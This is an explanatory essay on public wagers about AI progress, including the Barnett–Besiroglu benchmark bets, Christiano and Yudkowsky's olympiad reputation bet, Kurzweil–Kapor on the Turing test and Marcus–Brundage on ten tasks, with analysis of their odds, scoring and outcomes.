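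The two physical tasks were less neutral, because they effectively left people who held the fast-takeoff view with five milestones to choose from instead of seven. One commenter pointed out that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. The original poster argued more carefully that an AI could become dangerous by being extremely good at writing software, even if it understood the physical world little better than AI did in 2022. Barnett, however, found it baffling that anyone could expect AGI soon while robots still could not put away dishes and AI still struggled with mathematical word problems.

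### The odds

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds, so a taker needed to think it at least 50% likely that AI would reach two or more of the seven milestones by 1 January 2026. A taker could think this without much confidence in any one milestone. If the seven were independent, a 23% chance of each would be enough. In practice, they all depend partly on general progress in AI and so tend to arrive together or not at all, which means each would need a higher chance than that.

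For a deadline of 1 January 2030, takers had to risk $3 for every $1 they could win. Someone who staked $1,500 to win $500 would break even if the probability of winning was 75% (1,500/2,000). If the milestones were independent, that corresponds to a probability of about 34% for each. If the taker expected money to be worth half as much after a win, the break-even probability rose to 86%.

If the taker had to hand over the $1,500 stake at the start, the bet would have been a poor investment even for someone certain to win. Turning $1,500 into $2,000 between April 2022 and January 2030 is a return of about 3.8% a year, and one commenter complained that an index fund would do better. At 5% a year, $1,500 would grow to almost $2,200. But Barnett and Besiroglu do not seem to have asked for deposits, so a taker could keep the money invested and still break even with a 75% chance of winning.

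Someone who believed the original post could still consistently turn down the offer. Suppose a reader gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that it would pass at least two milestones on the way. To reach a 75% chance overall that AI passes two milestones, the reader must also think it has about a 64% chance of doing so in the futures where it does not become dangerous by then (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). The post gave no figure for this second probability.

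The 2026 version has the same gap. Three to seven years from April 2022 is April 2025 to April 2029, and if the 30% is spread evenly over that period, only about 5% falls before the deadline. To justify betting, someone would also have to believe that AI had about a 47% chance of passing two milestones by 2026 without becoming dangerous. A commenter who roughly agreed with the original post said he would not take the bet and could not see how it contradicted the post.

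Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post should have given them much more than a 30% chance. That is reasonable, but much more than 30% could still be less than 75%, or even less than 50%. Barnett also committed himself to very little by offering these odds. He and Besiroglu stood to gain from the 2030 bet as long as AI had less than a 75% chance of reaching two milestones. Barnett thought the chance was above 50%, so he expected to lose that bet, but he made it because the payout was good enough.

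### Repeated two-year contracts

Because few people want to wait eight years for $500, Barnett and Besiroglu offered the alternative of a series of two-year contracts that would run until the deadline. Besiroglu had described the procedure two weeks earlier in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), his page of brief notes on LessWrong, with five-year periods as his example.

The two people bet on the long-term question as usual. When the period ends, each privately reports a current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at the same time. Either person can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. For example, suppose the believer paid $500 for a promise of $1,000 if AI reached the milestones. If the reports average 70% after two years, the promise is worth $700, and the believer makes a $200 profit when the sceptic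 settles.

A sceptic who has changed his mind has a reason to hide it. To discourage this, Besiroglu proposed that both people must accept further bets, on either side, at the probabilities they report. Suppose both now believe 80%, but the sceptic reports 40%. The average falls from 80% to 60%, which saves him $200. But the believer can now buy another promise of $1,000 from him for $400, when both think it is worth $800, so the sceptic expects to lose $400 on the second bet. In this example, he expects to lose money overall by lying if the second bet is more than half as large as the first. Besiroglu said only that follow-up bets should be "relatively large".

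Other users objected to the idea. One doubted that two people who each thought the other irrational would move closer to the truth over time, and preferred to look for shorter-term events on which they disagreed. Another, MichaelStJules, pointed out that money could change hands even if nobody had learned anything. If a believer at 90% and a sceptic at 45% bet at even odds and neither changes their mind, their reports average 67.5%, and the sceptic owes $175 on the $1,000 promise. Besiroglu replied that in any bet the person with the more favourable odds expects to gain more. That is true, but the payment in an ordinary bet depends on an event in the world, while here it can depend entirely on how far each person's initial belief was from the odds.

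### Two takers, and two early concessions

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, staking $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. When another user asked Helm-Burger whether he should be paid upfront, as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, he said he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously and was not worried about the details. He was also betting only on "frightening progress" towards an AI takeoff, not on the takeoff itself, so he could expect to be alive to collect his winnings.

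Barnett began to doubt his side within three months. In June 2022 Google announced that its model Minerva had scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. By November he thought he would probably lose, and on 16 March 2023, less than a year into the bets, he conceded both.

GPT-4 had come out two days before and averaged 86.4% on MMLU. Some users thought that this, together with a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, had nearly settled the bet. Barnett pointed out that the average did not guarantee 80% in every subject, and that the $1 billion had to be the cost of one training run, not of a machine. But he was not looking forward to "years of people declaring victory early", and he thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality.

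Barnett did not ask Besiroglu to concede with him, and Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023. Both men paid. By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on fast progress, in his wager with Daniel Litt about AI and number theory papers.

Neither man had clearly lost when he conceded, because AI does not seem to have reached any of the seven milestones by the end of 2023. The concessions are better evidence of their honesty than a formal settlement would have been, but weaker evidence about AI, because they reflect only what the two sceptics had come to expect.

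### What was wrong with the milestones

In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines, and said he was shocked by how poorly he had reasoned about almost every item.

The clearest mistake was about MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a hard set of competition problems and had not downloaded it until Minerva's result came out. He then estimated that about 80% of the problems needed little more than plugging numbers into a formula. The earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, so it was weak evidence of what the best models of the time could do.

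Barnett concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The other person in the exchange thought this excused his mistake too easily, because it meant that existing models had abilities nobody had noticed, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner. That person offered a second bet with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time and did not want to research a replacement.

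He had not extrapolated the trends either. The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate is seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase, which would turn an $8 million training run into a $1 billion one if prices stayed the same. Scores on MMLU were also on course to pass 90% within a few years, and random guessing already gets 25%. (A commenter thought he was now being unfair to MMLU, since ordinary people average only about 35% on it.)

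AlphaCode's developers had found that the APPS tests for coding systems sometimes passed incorrect programs. Barnett now thought he had relied on an exaggerated view of the olympiad's difficulty. He had wanted the Tesla milestone to set a standard close to human driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the standard was lower than he had intended. He still thought he was right about the dishes milestone.

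### The seven milestones on 1 January 2026

AI had reached two of the seven milestones by the first deadline, which was enough for Tomás B. to win. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its model o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. Unreleased models reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Math competitions*. In February 2025, when AI had reached only the MATH milestone, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* already gave Barnett and Besiroglu only an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. In September 2024, Manifold traders had put their chance of winning the 2030 version at 1.9%.

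MMLU looked like one of the easiest items but was probably close to impossible. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each subject. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions, and the official answer was wrong for about a third of all the virology questions. A model that knew every correct answer would score at most about 67% on that sample. The best models scored about 60% on it and around 90% on the questions without errors. A model could pass 80% on the full virology set only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key, most likely because it had seen the key in training, which the terms of the bet ruled out as cheating.

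*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a best competition-level APPS score of 23.3%, by a system built on GPT-4. This is far below 80%, but the models in the survey's APPS results were already old by 2025, when researchers had mostly moved on to other programming tests. Newer models might well have passed 80% if anyone had tested them on APPS and published the scores. Barnett said on Manifold that he would almost certainly lose unless people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen. People do seem to have mostly stopped publishing APPS results.

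The original post's author thought only two of the milestones, MMLU and APPS, were likely in the dangerous future the post described, but knew less about the two mathematical ones. AI passed both mathematical milestones but, as far as the published scores show, did not pass the MMLU or APPS milestones.

The status of the other three is less certain. No laboratory is known to have come near 10^30 operations in a training run, but companies rarely publish enough to show whether a run would have cost $1 billion at cloud prices. The robot and Tesla milestones depended on published, detailed failure rates, and nobody seems to have published figures that meet the criteria.

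The early concessions avoided a possible dispute over the MATH score, which a strict judge might have thrown out. In 2024 a commenter cited a paper as evidence that models had seen MATH problems in training. Another replied that the paper's altered problems could have been harder for anyone, since they used different numbers and had not been tested on people. If MATH did not count, the olympiad would be the only milestone that AI had clearly reached, and the 2026 bet would depend on the cost of a training run.

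### Why so few takers?

After Barnett conceded, one user wondered why so few people had taken such a favorable bet, when dozens or hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines must have seen it. "Perhaps that says something about actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs?" the user asked. Tomás B. seems to have had a similar concern at the time, since he remarked that being the only taker at even odds ought to have worried him, but that he "foolishly" still expected to win.

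Barnett and Besiroglu had offered only $1,000 in total, though, and the first two takers used all of it. At least two more people said they were willing to bet or would have liked to. One wanted the bet cancelled if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down, and the other thought he had arrived too late. Another commenter offered believers substantially better odds at almost any stake, and nobody in the thread accepted. That is some evidence that demand was low, though accepting would have meant trusting a stranger who preferred to make arrangements over a chat app.

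The terms put off others. One commenter found the benchmarks plausible, but could not imagine anyone filming hundreds of dishwasher loads to prove a robot's reliability, and asked why only Tesla's cars counted. Several people repeated the complaint that money would matter less if AI came soon. Another thought $1,000 was too little to show that Barnett and Besiroglu were even "mildly serious", and someone replied that the same sum had nearly been lifesaving for people they knew. The same argument came up in 2025 in the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Marcus thought larger bets made people at least a little more serious, and another user, Jason, answered that stakes should be judged relative to the bettor's income.

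The best evidence that refusing a bet reveals little about a person's forecast came from a sceptic. One commenter who worked with robots predicted that AI would reach none of the milestones by 2026 and only one, the $1 billion training run, by 2030, though he was unsure about Tesla. Another user offered him Barnett's side of the 2030 bet, which he thought likely to win and which would earn him three dollars for each dollar he risked. He declined, saying he was not interested in betting money, and nobody would take that as a sign that he secretly expected fast progress.

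Barnett did not accept that the believers had been insincere. He thought few people had realised how weak the benchmarks were, because it was hard to tell without looking into the details, which he had not done himself. His explanation is more convincing. If a man with money at stake had not opened the MATH dataset, most of his readers surely hadn't either, and someone who had never looked at the tests had no good reason to be 75% sure that AI would pass two of them. One user did claim to be sure that AI would reach all seven milestones by 2024, but said they weren't betting because others had already taken the bet. A bet that AI would reach all seven by then would have lost.

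### Losing the bet and keeping 2047

In December 2022, a month after he first said he would probably lose the bet, Barnett published *Updating my AI timelines*. His median date for transformative AI was now about 2047, and his most likely year was around 2035. He defined its arrival as the first year in which world economic output rises more than 30% above its previous peak, or an event of similar importance.

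When Barnett conceded in March 2023, one user argued that the bet had tested the forecast of AGI in three to seven years, that the forecast had passed, and that Barnett should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, and the arithmetic supports him. How much an event should change someone's confidence in a theory depends on how much more likely the event was if the theory is true than if it is false, so milestones that both sides think fairly likely cannot do much to settle a disagreement between them. Suppose that before the bet Barnett gave dangerous AI by 2029 a 5% chance. Suppose he was also certain that AI would pass two milestones first if that was going to happen, and thought it had a 50% chance of passing them otherwise. Learning that AI had passed them should raise his 5% to about 10% (0.05 divided by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5). Under the same assumptions, someone who started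 at 30% should move to about 46%.

The losses changed his mind about some things, or at least coincided with the change. He said that over the previous two years his median for AI that scored very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had already moved to 2047 before losing, and he kept that forecast afterward. Using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models were closer to reliable reasoning than he had thought. He had also built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and had come to expect that companies might spend $10 billion or more on training.

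A large gap remained between an AI that does well in tests and one that changes the world. Barnett expected regulation to delay the second by three to ten years, down from the twenty he had previously imagined. He also allowed for wars and other catastrophes, and for a 15% chance that people who think as he does are fundamentally wrong about AI. Without these obstacles, he would lean towards betting on transformative AI before 2039. The possible delays make his median later than his most likely year, and an AI's score on MATH is almost no help in predicting how long they will last.

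Barnett's critics thought he was underrating the tests. One argued that an AI able to invent methods for new mathematical problems should be able to do the same in other work, including AI research. The same critic argued that a warning is useful only if it comes well before the danger, so passing the milestones would be a reason to act even if most of the economy had not changed. Barnett partly agreed, since he thought AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before it could raise world growth above 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which threshold should be called AGI.

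Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at nearly everything) before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But the analysis also makes Barnett's point that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress. A more demanding definition does not necessarily solve this problem. In January 2026 a commenter on Grilo's offer argued that a system could meet every condition in Metaculus's definition of AGI and still clearly not be a general intelligence.

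A bet on Barnett's own forecast would have to be about the economy and would take much longer to resolve. He has also made such a bet, with Bryan Caplan, on whether explosive growth will arrive by 2043.

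## A wager of reputation on the mathematics olympiad: Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two months before Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what its developers intend, published a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky over one of the same milestones, gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at less than 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16%. They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a measure of how much more others should trust his forecasts.

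### Gradual or sudden?

The olympiad bet was a proxy for a much larger disagreement, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had debated in a long online chat the previous September. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

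Yudkowsky mainly argued that a small change in design can greatly change what a system can do. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way there. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He therefore expected useful abilities to appear early in a weak form and then improve. He also thought that big jumps happen mostly in fields where few people have spent much money, and that companies would have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it mattered most.

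Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on what would happen by 2025, but he and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims were about AI well past the human level, and that his view was compatible with many paths to that point. They also argued about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a high level, while Christiano thought it was still almost useless, but both expected later versions to be better.

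Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were much likelier if Christiano was right, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the first to happen, and did not expect the second until after the most dangerous period. He was willing to bet on economic growth, and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win that bet early only if the world looked likely to end before four such years could pass. Christiano admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying" to pay someone just before the end.

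### Two forecasts

The olympiad is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of them win gold. A group of researchers had already proposed an "IMO Grand Challenge" for AI, and Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to meet it by the end of 2025. He would not bet on the challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source, so he and Christiano dropped it.

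Christiano first thought 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate to 8% within a week, after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals. He noticed that a program could solve many geometry problems and inequalities by mechanical methods, and that it would have four chances of an easy year because there were four contests.

Christiano was more confident that AI would fail at the hardest problem, and gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve it in any of the four years. Under his rule, the hardest problem was usually problem 6 but in some years problem 3, depending on the branches of mathematics involved. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought the gap between his two forecasts should be wider. The commenter pointed out that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 points by solving the five easier problems without coming close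 to solving the sixth. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem.

### Credit in bits

To score two forecasters against each other, divide the probability that one gave to what actually happened by the probability the other gave, and take the logarithm to base 2. For gold, this gives

- log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold
- log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano if none does

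A difference of one bit doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. An observer who starts by trusting both men equally and averaging their forecasts should, under Bayes' rule, multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave to the outcome. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have twice Christiano's weight. After four years without one, Christiano would have about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. The second change is smaller because Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would surprise him only slightly more than it would Christiano.

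The commenter who opened a Manifold market on the question worked out a roughly equivalent bet. Each man would start with 1,000 units of play money. Christiano would pay Yudkowsky 333 units if an AI won gold, and Yudkowsky would pay Christiano 37 if it did not.

This logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but neither man could expect to gain much from an honest forecast. Christiano's expected gain was about 0.04 bits by his own forecast of 8% (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1), and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05 bits by his own forecast of 16%. Each would need at least twenty independent bets like this one to expect to gain one bit. Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

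Christiano also suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 if none did. Yudkowsky left his forecast at 16%.

One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied it by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and by more if the medal came in 2022 than if it came in 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He said the doubling was right for a formal mixture of two forecasters, but that people already had other evidence about both of them. He also said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas people wanted to know whose general picture of AI was correct. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote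 and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

### Gold in July 2025

Google had come close in 2024, when its systems scored 28 points, enough for silver. But experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took two to three days.

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year. In the announcement, which appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the company's Alexander Wei said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI and agreed on every score. The model solved the first five problems and gave no solution to the sixth.

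Two days later Google reported the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their model also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Google had trained it further on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but did not check the model or how Google had run it.

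Christiano set out detailed conditions before the contest, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only complete solutions would count. This made no difference to the result, since five complete solutions are worth 35 points. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A system could write many proofs and select one to submit, but a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best.

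The hardest condition to check is that the company must have built the system and chosen its settings before the contest began on 15 July. Neither company stated in its announcement when it stopped making changes. But Christiano had said he would give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest, unless there were clear signs that the company had adjusted the system after a failure. Both companies announced their results within that week.

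The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious and declined to comment on any AI results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that students who might not even win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold if they had more time, worked as a team or let their leader pick the best answers. A team could also withdraw quietly after a bad result. Such withdrawals did not matter to the bet, because one success by any company was enough, but they make it harder to judge how reliably AI could win gold at the time.

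Traders had also worried that the bet's deadline was ambiguous. Yudkowsky's original wording required only that the technical ability exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's required an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given 10%, not 8%, if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until December. Yudkowsky wrote on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he expected the two of them to work out who had won. The July results met both versions, and a commenter under the original post reported that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

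Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found this less clear. He noted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) that Christiano had mostly doubted AI would solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 it did not. (Google's 2024 system had solved that year's problem 6, but not within the time limit.) That is a fair defence of Christiano's judgement, but it does not change the result, because he had made a separate forecast about gold. He got no credit for his 4% forecast on the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky had not given a number to compare it with. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

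The wording mattered far more in a real-money market on whether an AI would win olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Its rules relied on two outside contests to show that an AI had won, including the Grand Challenge, which had an open-source requirement. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists trades of "yes" at a tenth of a cent.

### Five hundred dollars on the same event

In 2023 a LessWrong user called azsantosk made a cash bet on the olympiad with Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. They used the conditions of a Metaculus question but again dropped an open-source requirement, as azsantosk explained in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. Azsantosk appears to have won based on the 2025 results, though neither seems to have announced a payment.

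If the odds were even, azsantosk put the chance above 50% and Vassar put it below. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected no gold medal, so an even bet between them would have made no sense. Their published probabilities still showed how much they disagreed.

Vassar asked how winning such a bet could change people's minds, and $500 does not do that by itself. azsantosk hoped that people who committed to a view beforehand would be more surprised when they turned out to be wrong. azsantosk thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. A loss would have meant that superintelligence was further away, and that the obstacle was probably poor methods of searching for solutions rather than a lack of computing power.

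Other users doubted that the olympiad could show so much. One expected AI to become extremely good at mathematics while remaining incompetent at most real tasks, much as AlphaGo Zero is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else. Christiano asked why a failure would point to search, since it might just mean the models needed to be bigger. But he thought olympiad problems were not very far from the work scientists do. He would have been surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power and suitable training data could not take AI from olympiad gold to transformative research.

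### Reputation as a stake

Because the wager staked reputation, nobody had to set money aside for three years to back Christiano or Yudkowsky. On Manifold, a trader who pushed the price down from 58% to 40% in 2022 thought the trade was a bargain, but complained that it would tie up play money until the market closed. Staking reputation also avoids the problem of winnings that arrive too late to use. Yudkowsky wants people to take his warnings seriously, and a correct forecast in 2025 could help with that while there was still time to act on them, which would be much more useful to him than another $500.

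A reputational bet is much harder to collect on than a cash bet, though. Vassar would owe $500 however carelessly the two of them had chosen their odds, but Christiano could reasonably tell people to ignore most of the credit he had promised. An audience could also give Yudkowsky too much credit, remembering that he won but not that he had given the event only a 16% chance.

The choice of question can also distort the score. Christiano thought there had been adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of his that seemed most wrong. A bettor can do the same when wagering money, but a single reputational bet has too much influence if people treat it as a test of everything the two forecasters believe.

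### What gold says about takeoff

Christiano wrote in 2022 that if AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said he would raise them less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Even those smaller changes rest on weak evidence. Christiano called the forecast a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would be little evidence of whether progress is smooth in fields where companies spend heavily. His 8% reflected his judgement of how hard the problems were as much as his view of AI, and he had raised it from near zero without learning anything new about AI.

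People could also expect gold without believing in a sudden takeoff. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given it more than 16%, which made Christiano uneasy because he had wanted Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. Superforecasters in a tournament later that year, however, thought gold even less likely than Christiano did. If many people who expect gradual progress would have given gold at least as high a probability as Yudkowsky did, the success of his forecast is barely evidence for his theory.

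The result did surprise people close to the work. Wei recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he thought gold was "really unlikely in 2025". The Manifold price was only 45% shortly before the contest. But smooth progress can still arrive earlier than people expect. Google's score rose by one problem in a year, from 28 to 35 points, while its system became much faster and no longer needed anyone to translate the questions.

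The contest was also an unusually poor measure of how far AI had come. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where the hardest problems score 50. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or below but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many easy problems. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, so Epoch AI thought the new results mainly showed that models had become more reliable. If the contest had included two hard problems, as it usually does, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won his 0.13 bits.

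Someone who gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance would raise that to 46% after applying Yudkowsky's full bit, or to 31% using the sceptical commenter's factor of 1.05. The second figure is easier to defend, because the bit measures how well Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast one contest, and both of their theories allowed for either result.

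## Bets settled by judges: Kurzweil and Kapor, Marcus and Brundage, Caplan and Barnett

An AI can win gold at the mathematics olympiad without being able to follow a film or hold a convincing conversation. Three other bets use broader tests, but these need human judges, who can affect the odds as much as the AI does.

### Kurzweil, Kapor and the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people (the "foils") and try to tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, including how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules the two men agreed on.

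A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit that administers the bet, chooses the third member. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges do not know. Each judge talks to the computer and to each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

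The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or exceed that of two of the three human foils.

The ranking is hard to pass even for a perfect imitation of a person. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the foils, so each ranks the four at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. The computer would then pass both parts about 56% of the time. A session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee will have to decide how many passes to require, and its third member could have the deciding vote.

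The rules let Kurzweil call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, though the foundation need not run more than two before the final one. Each early session gives him another chance to win, but Kapor can't win until the end. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by any machine, including an external computer. Taken literally, this would disqualify nearly everyone who might serve as a judge or foil in 2029, but the two men can agree to change a rule that proves unworkable.

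Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer would need to communicate at least as competently as a person. Forecasters now mostly expect a computer to manage this, and on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) they have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. Kurzweil has been stricter than he needed to be by rejecting earlier announcements that a computer had passed a Turing test.

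### Marcus and Brundage: ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of generative AI (he is not the Marcus who bet on an AI market crash). Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Two months later, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by then:

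- Watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of the quality that the *New York Times* prints, without obvious fabrications.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
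- Write persuasive legal briefs without making up any cases.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Joining together existing libraries does not count.
- Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
- Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human involvement.
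- Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
- Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage's break-even probability is therefore 20,000/22,000, or 91%. He is offering the long odds, which in most bets on AI come from the sceptic. The bet is much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because it favours him if he thinks AI's chance is anywhere below 91%. He and Brundage warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

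To reach 91% overall, Brundage would need to give each task about an 89% chance if the ten were independent. The tasks aren't independent, since an AI that can write a prize-winning novel can presumably also answer questions about one. But he wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten, and three of them demand work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Even if AI were certain to do the other seven, each of those three would need a 55% chance to give him a 91% chance of getting at least one, again treating them as independent.

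An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, which implies an expected loss of about $16,000 for him. The site's users were not pessimistic about AI in general, since they gave a 96% chance that before 2030 it would do at least three of five tasks Marcus had proposed in 2022. Those five included the novel, film, code and proof tasks that are also in the bet with Brundage. The later bet has an earlier deadline, requires a larger share of the tasks and adds the three prize-level ones. By the logarithmic measure that Christiano and Yudkowsky used, someone who gave Brundage a 91% chance would gain about 2.4 bits of credit over the Metaculus forecasters if he won, and lose about 3.2 if he lost.

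### Who decides, and what AI can do now

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will settle their bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must consider whether a task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for which the terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count as achieved even if nobody has demonstrated it. Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmark bet had no such provision, so AI could miss a milestone because researchers had stopped publishing scores. However, Marcus and Brundage's judges have to estimate what a team could have built, and two reasonable panels could disagree. They must also decide how much developers may adapt a system to a task, since ten completely separate systems would not count.

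Brundage had already had trouble with a bet that had no such panel. In 2017 he bet $100 that a program would beat StarCraft professionals in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, but it may have won by giving commands faster than a person can. His opponent's *A list of all my bets* marks the result as "unclear" because both men had assumed the match would be fair but hadn't defined what that meant.

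Mathematicians have helped rewrite one of the ten tasks. Daniel Litt, who later lost the bet about number theory papers, raised concerns about the proof task with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. The revised version uses only proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that can be connected to those results with limited extra reading. The AI must convert the proofs in all 20 papers, which is a strict requirement. An AI that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds with 99% would pass 82% of the time.

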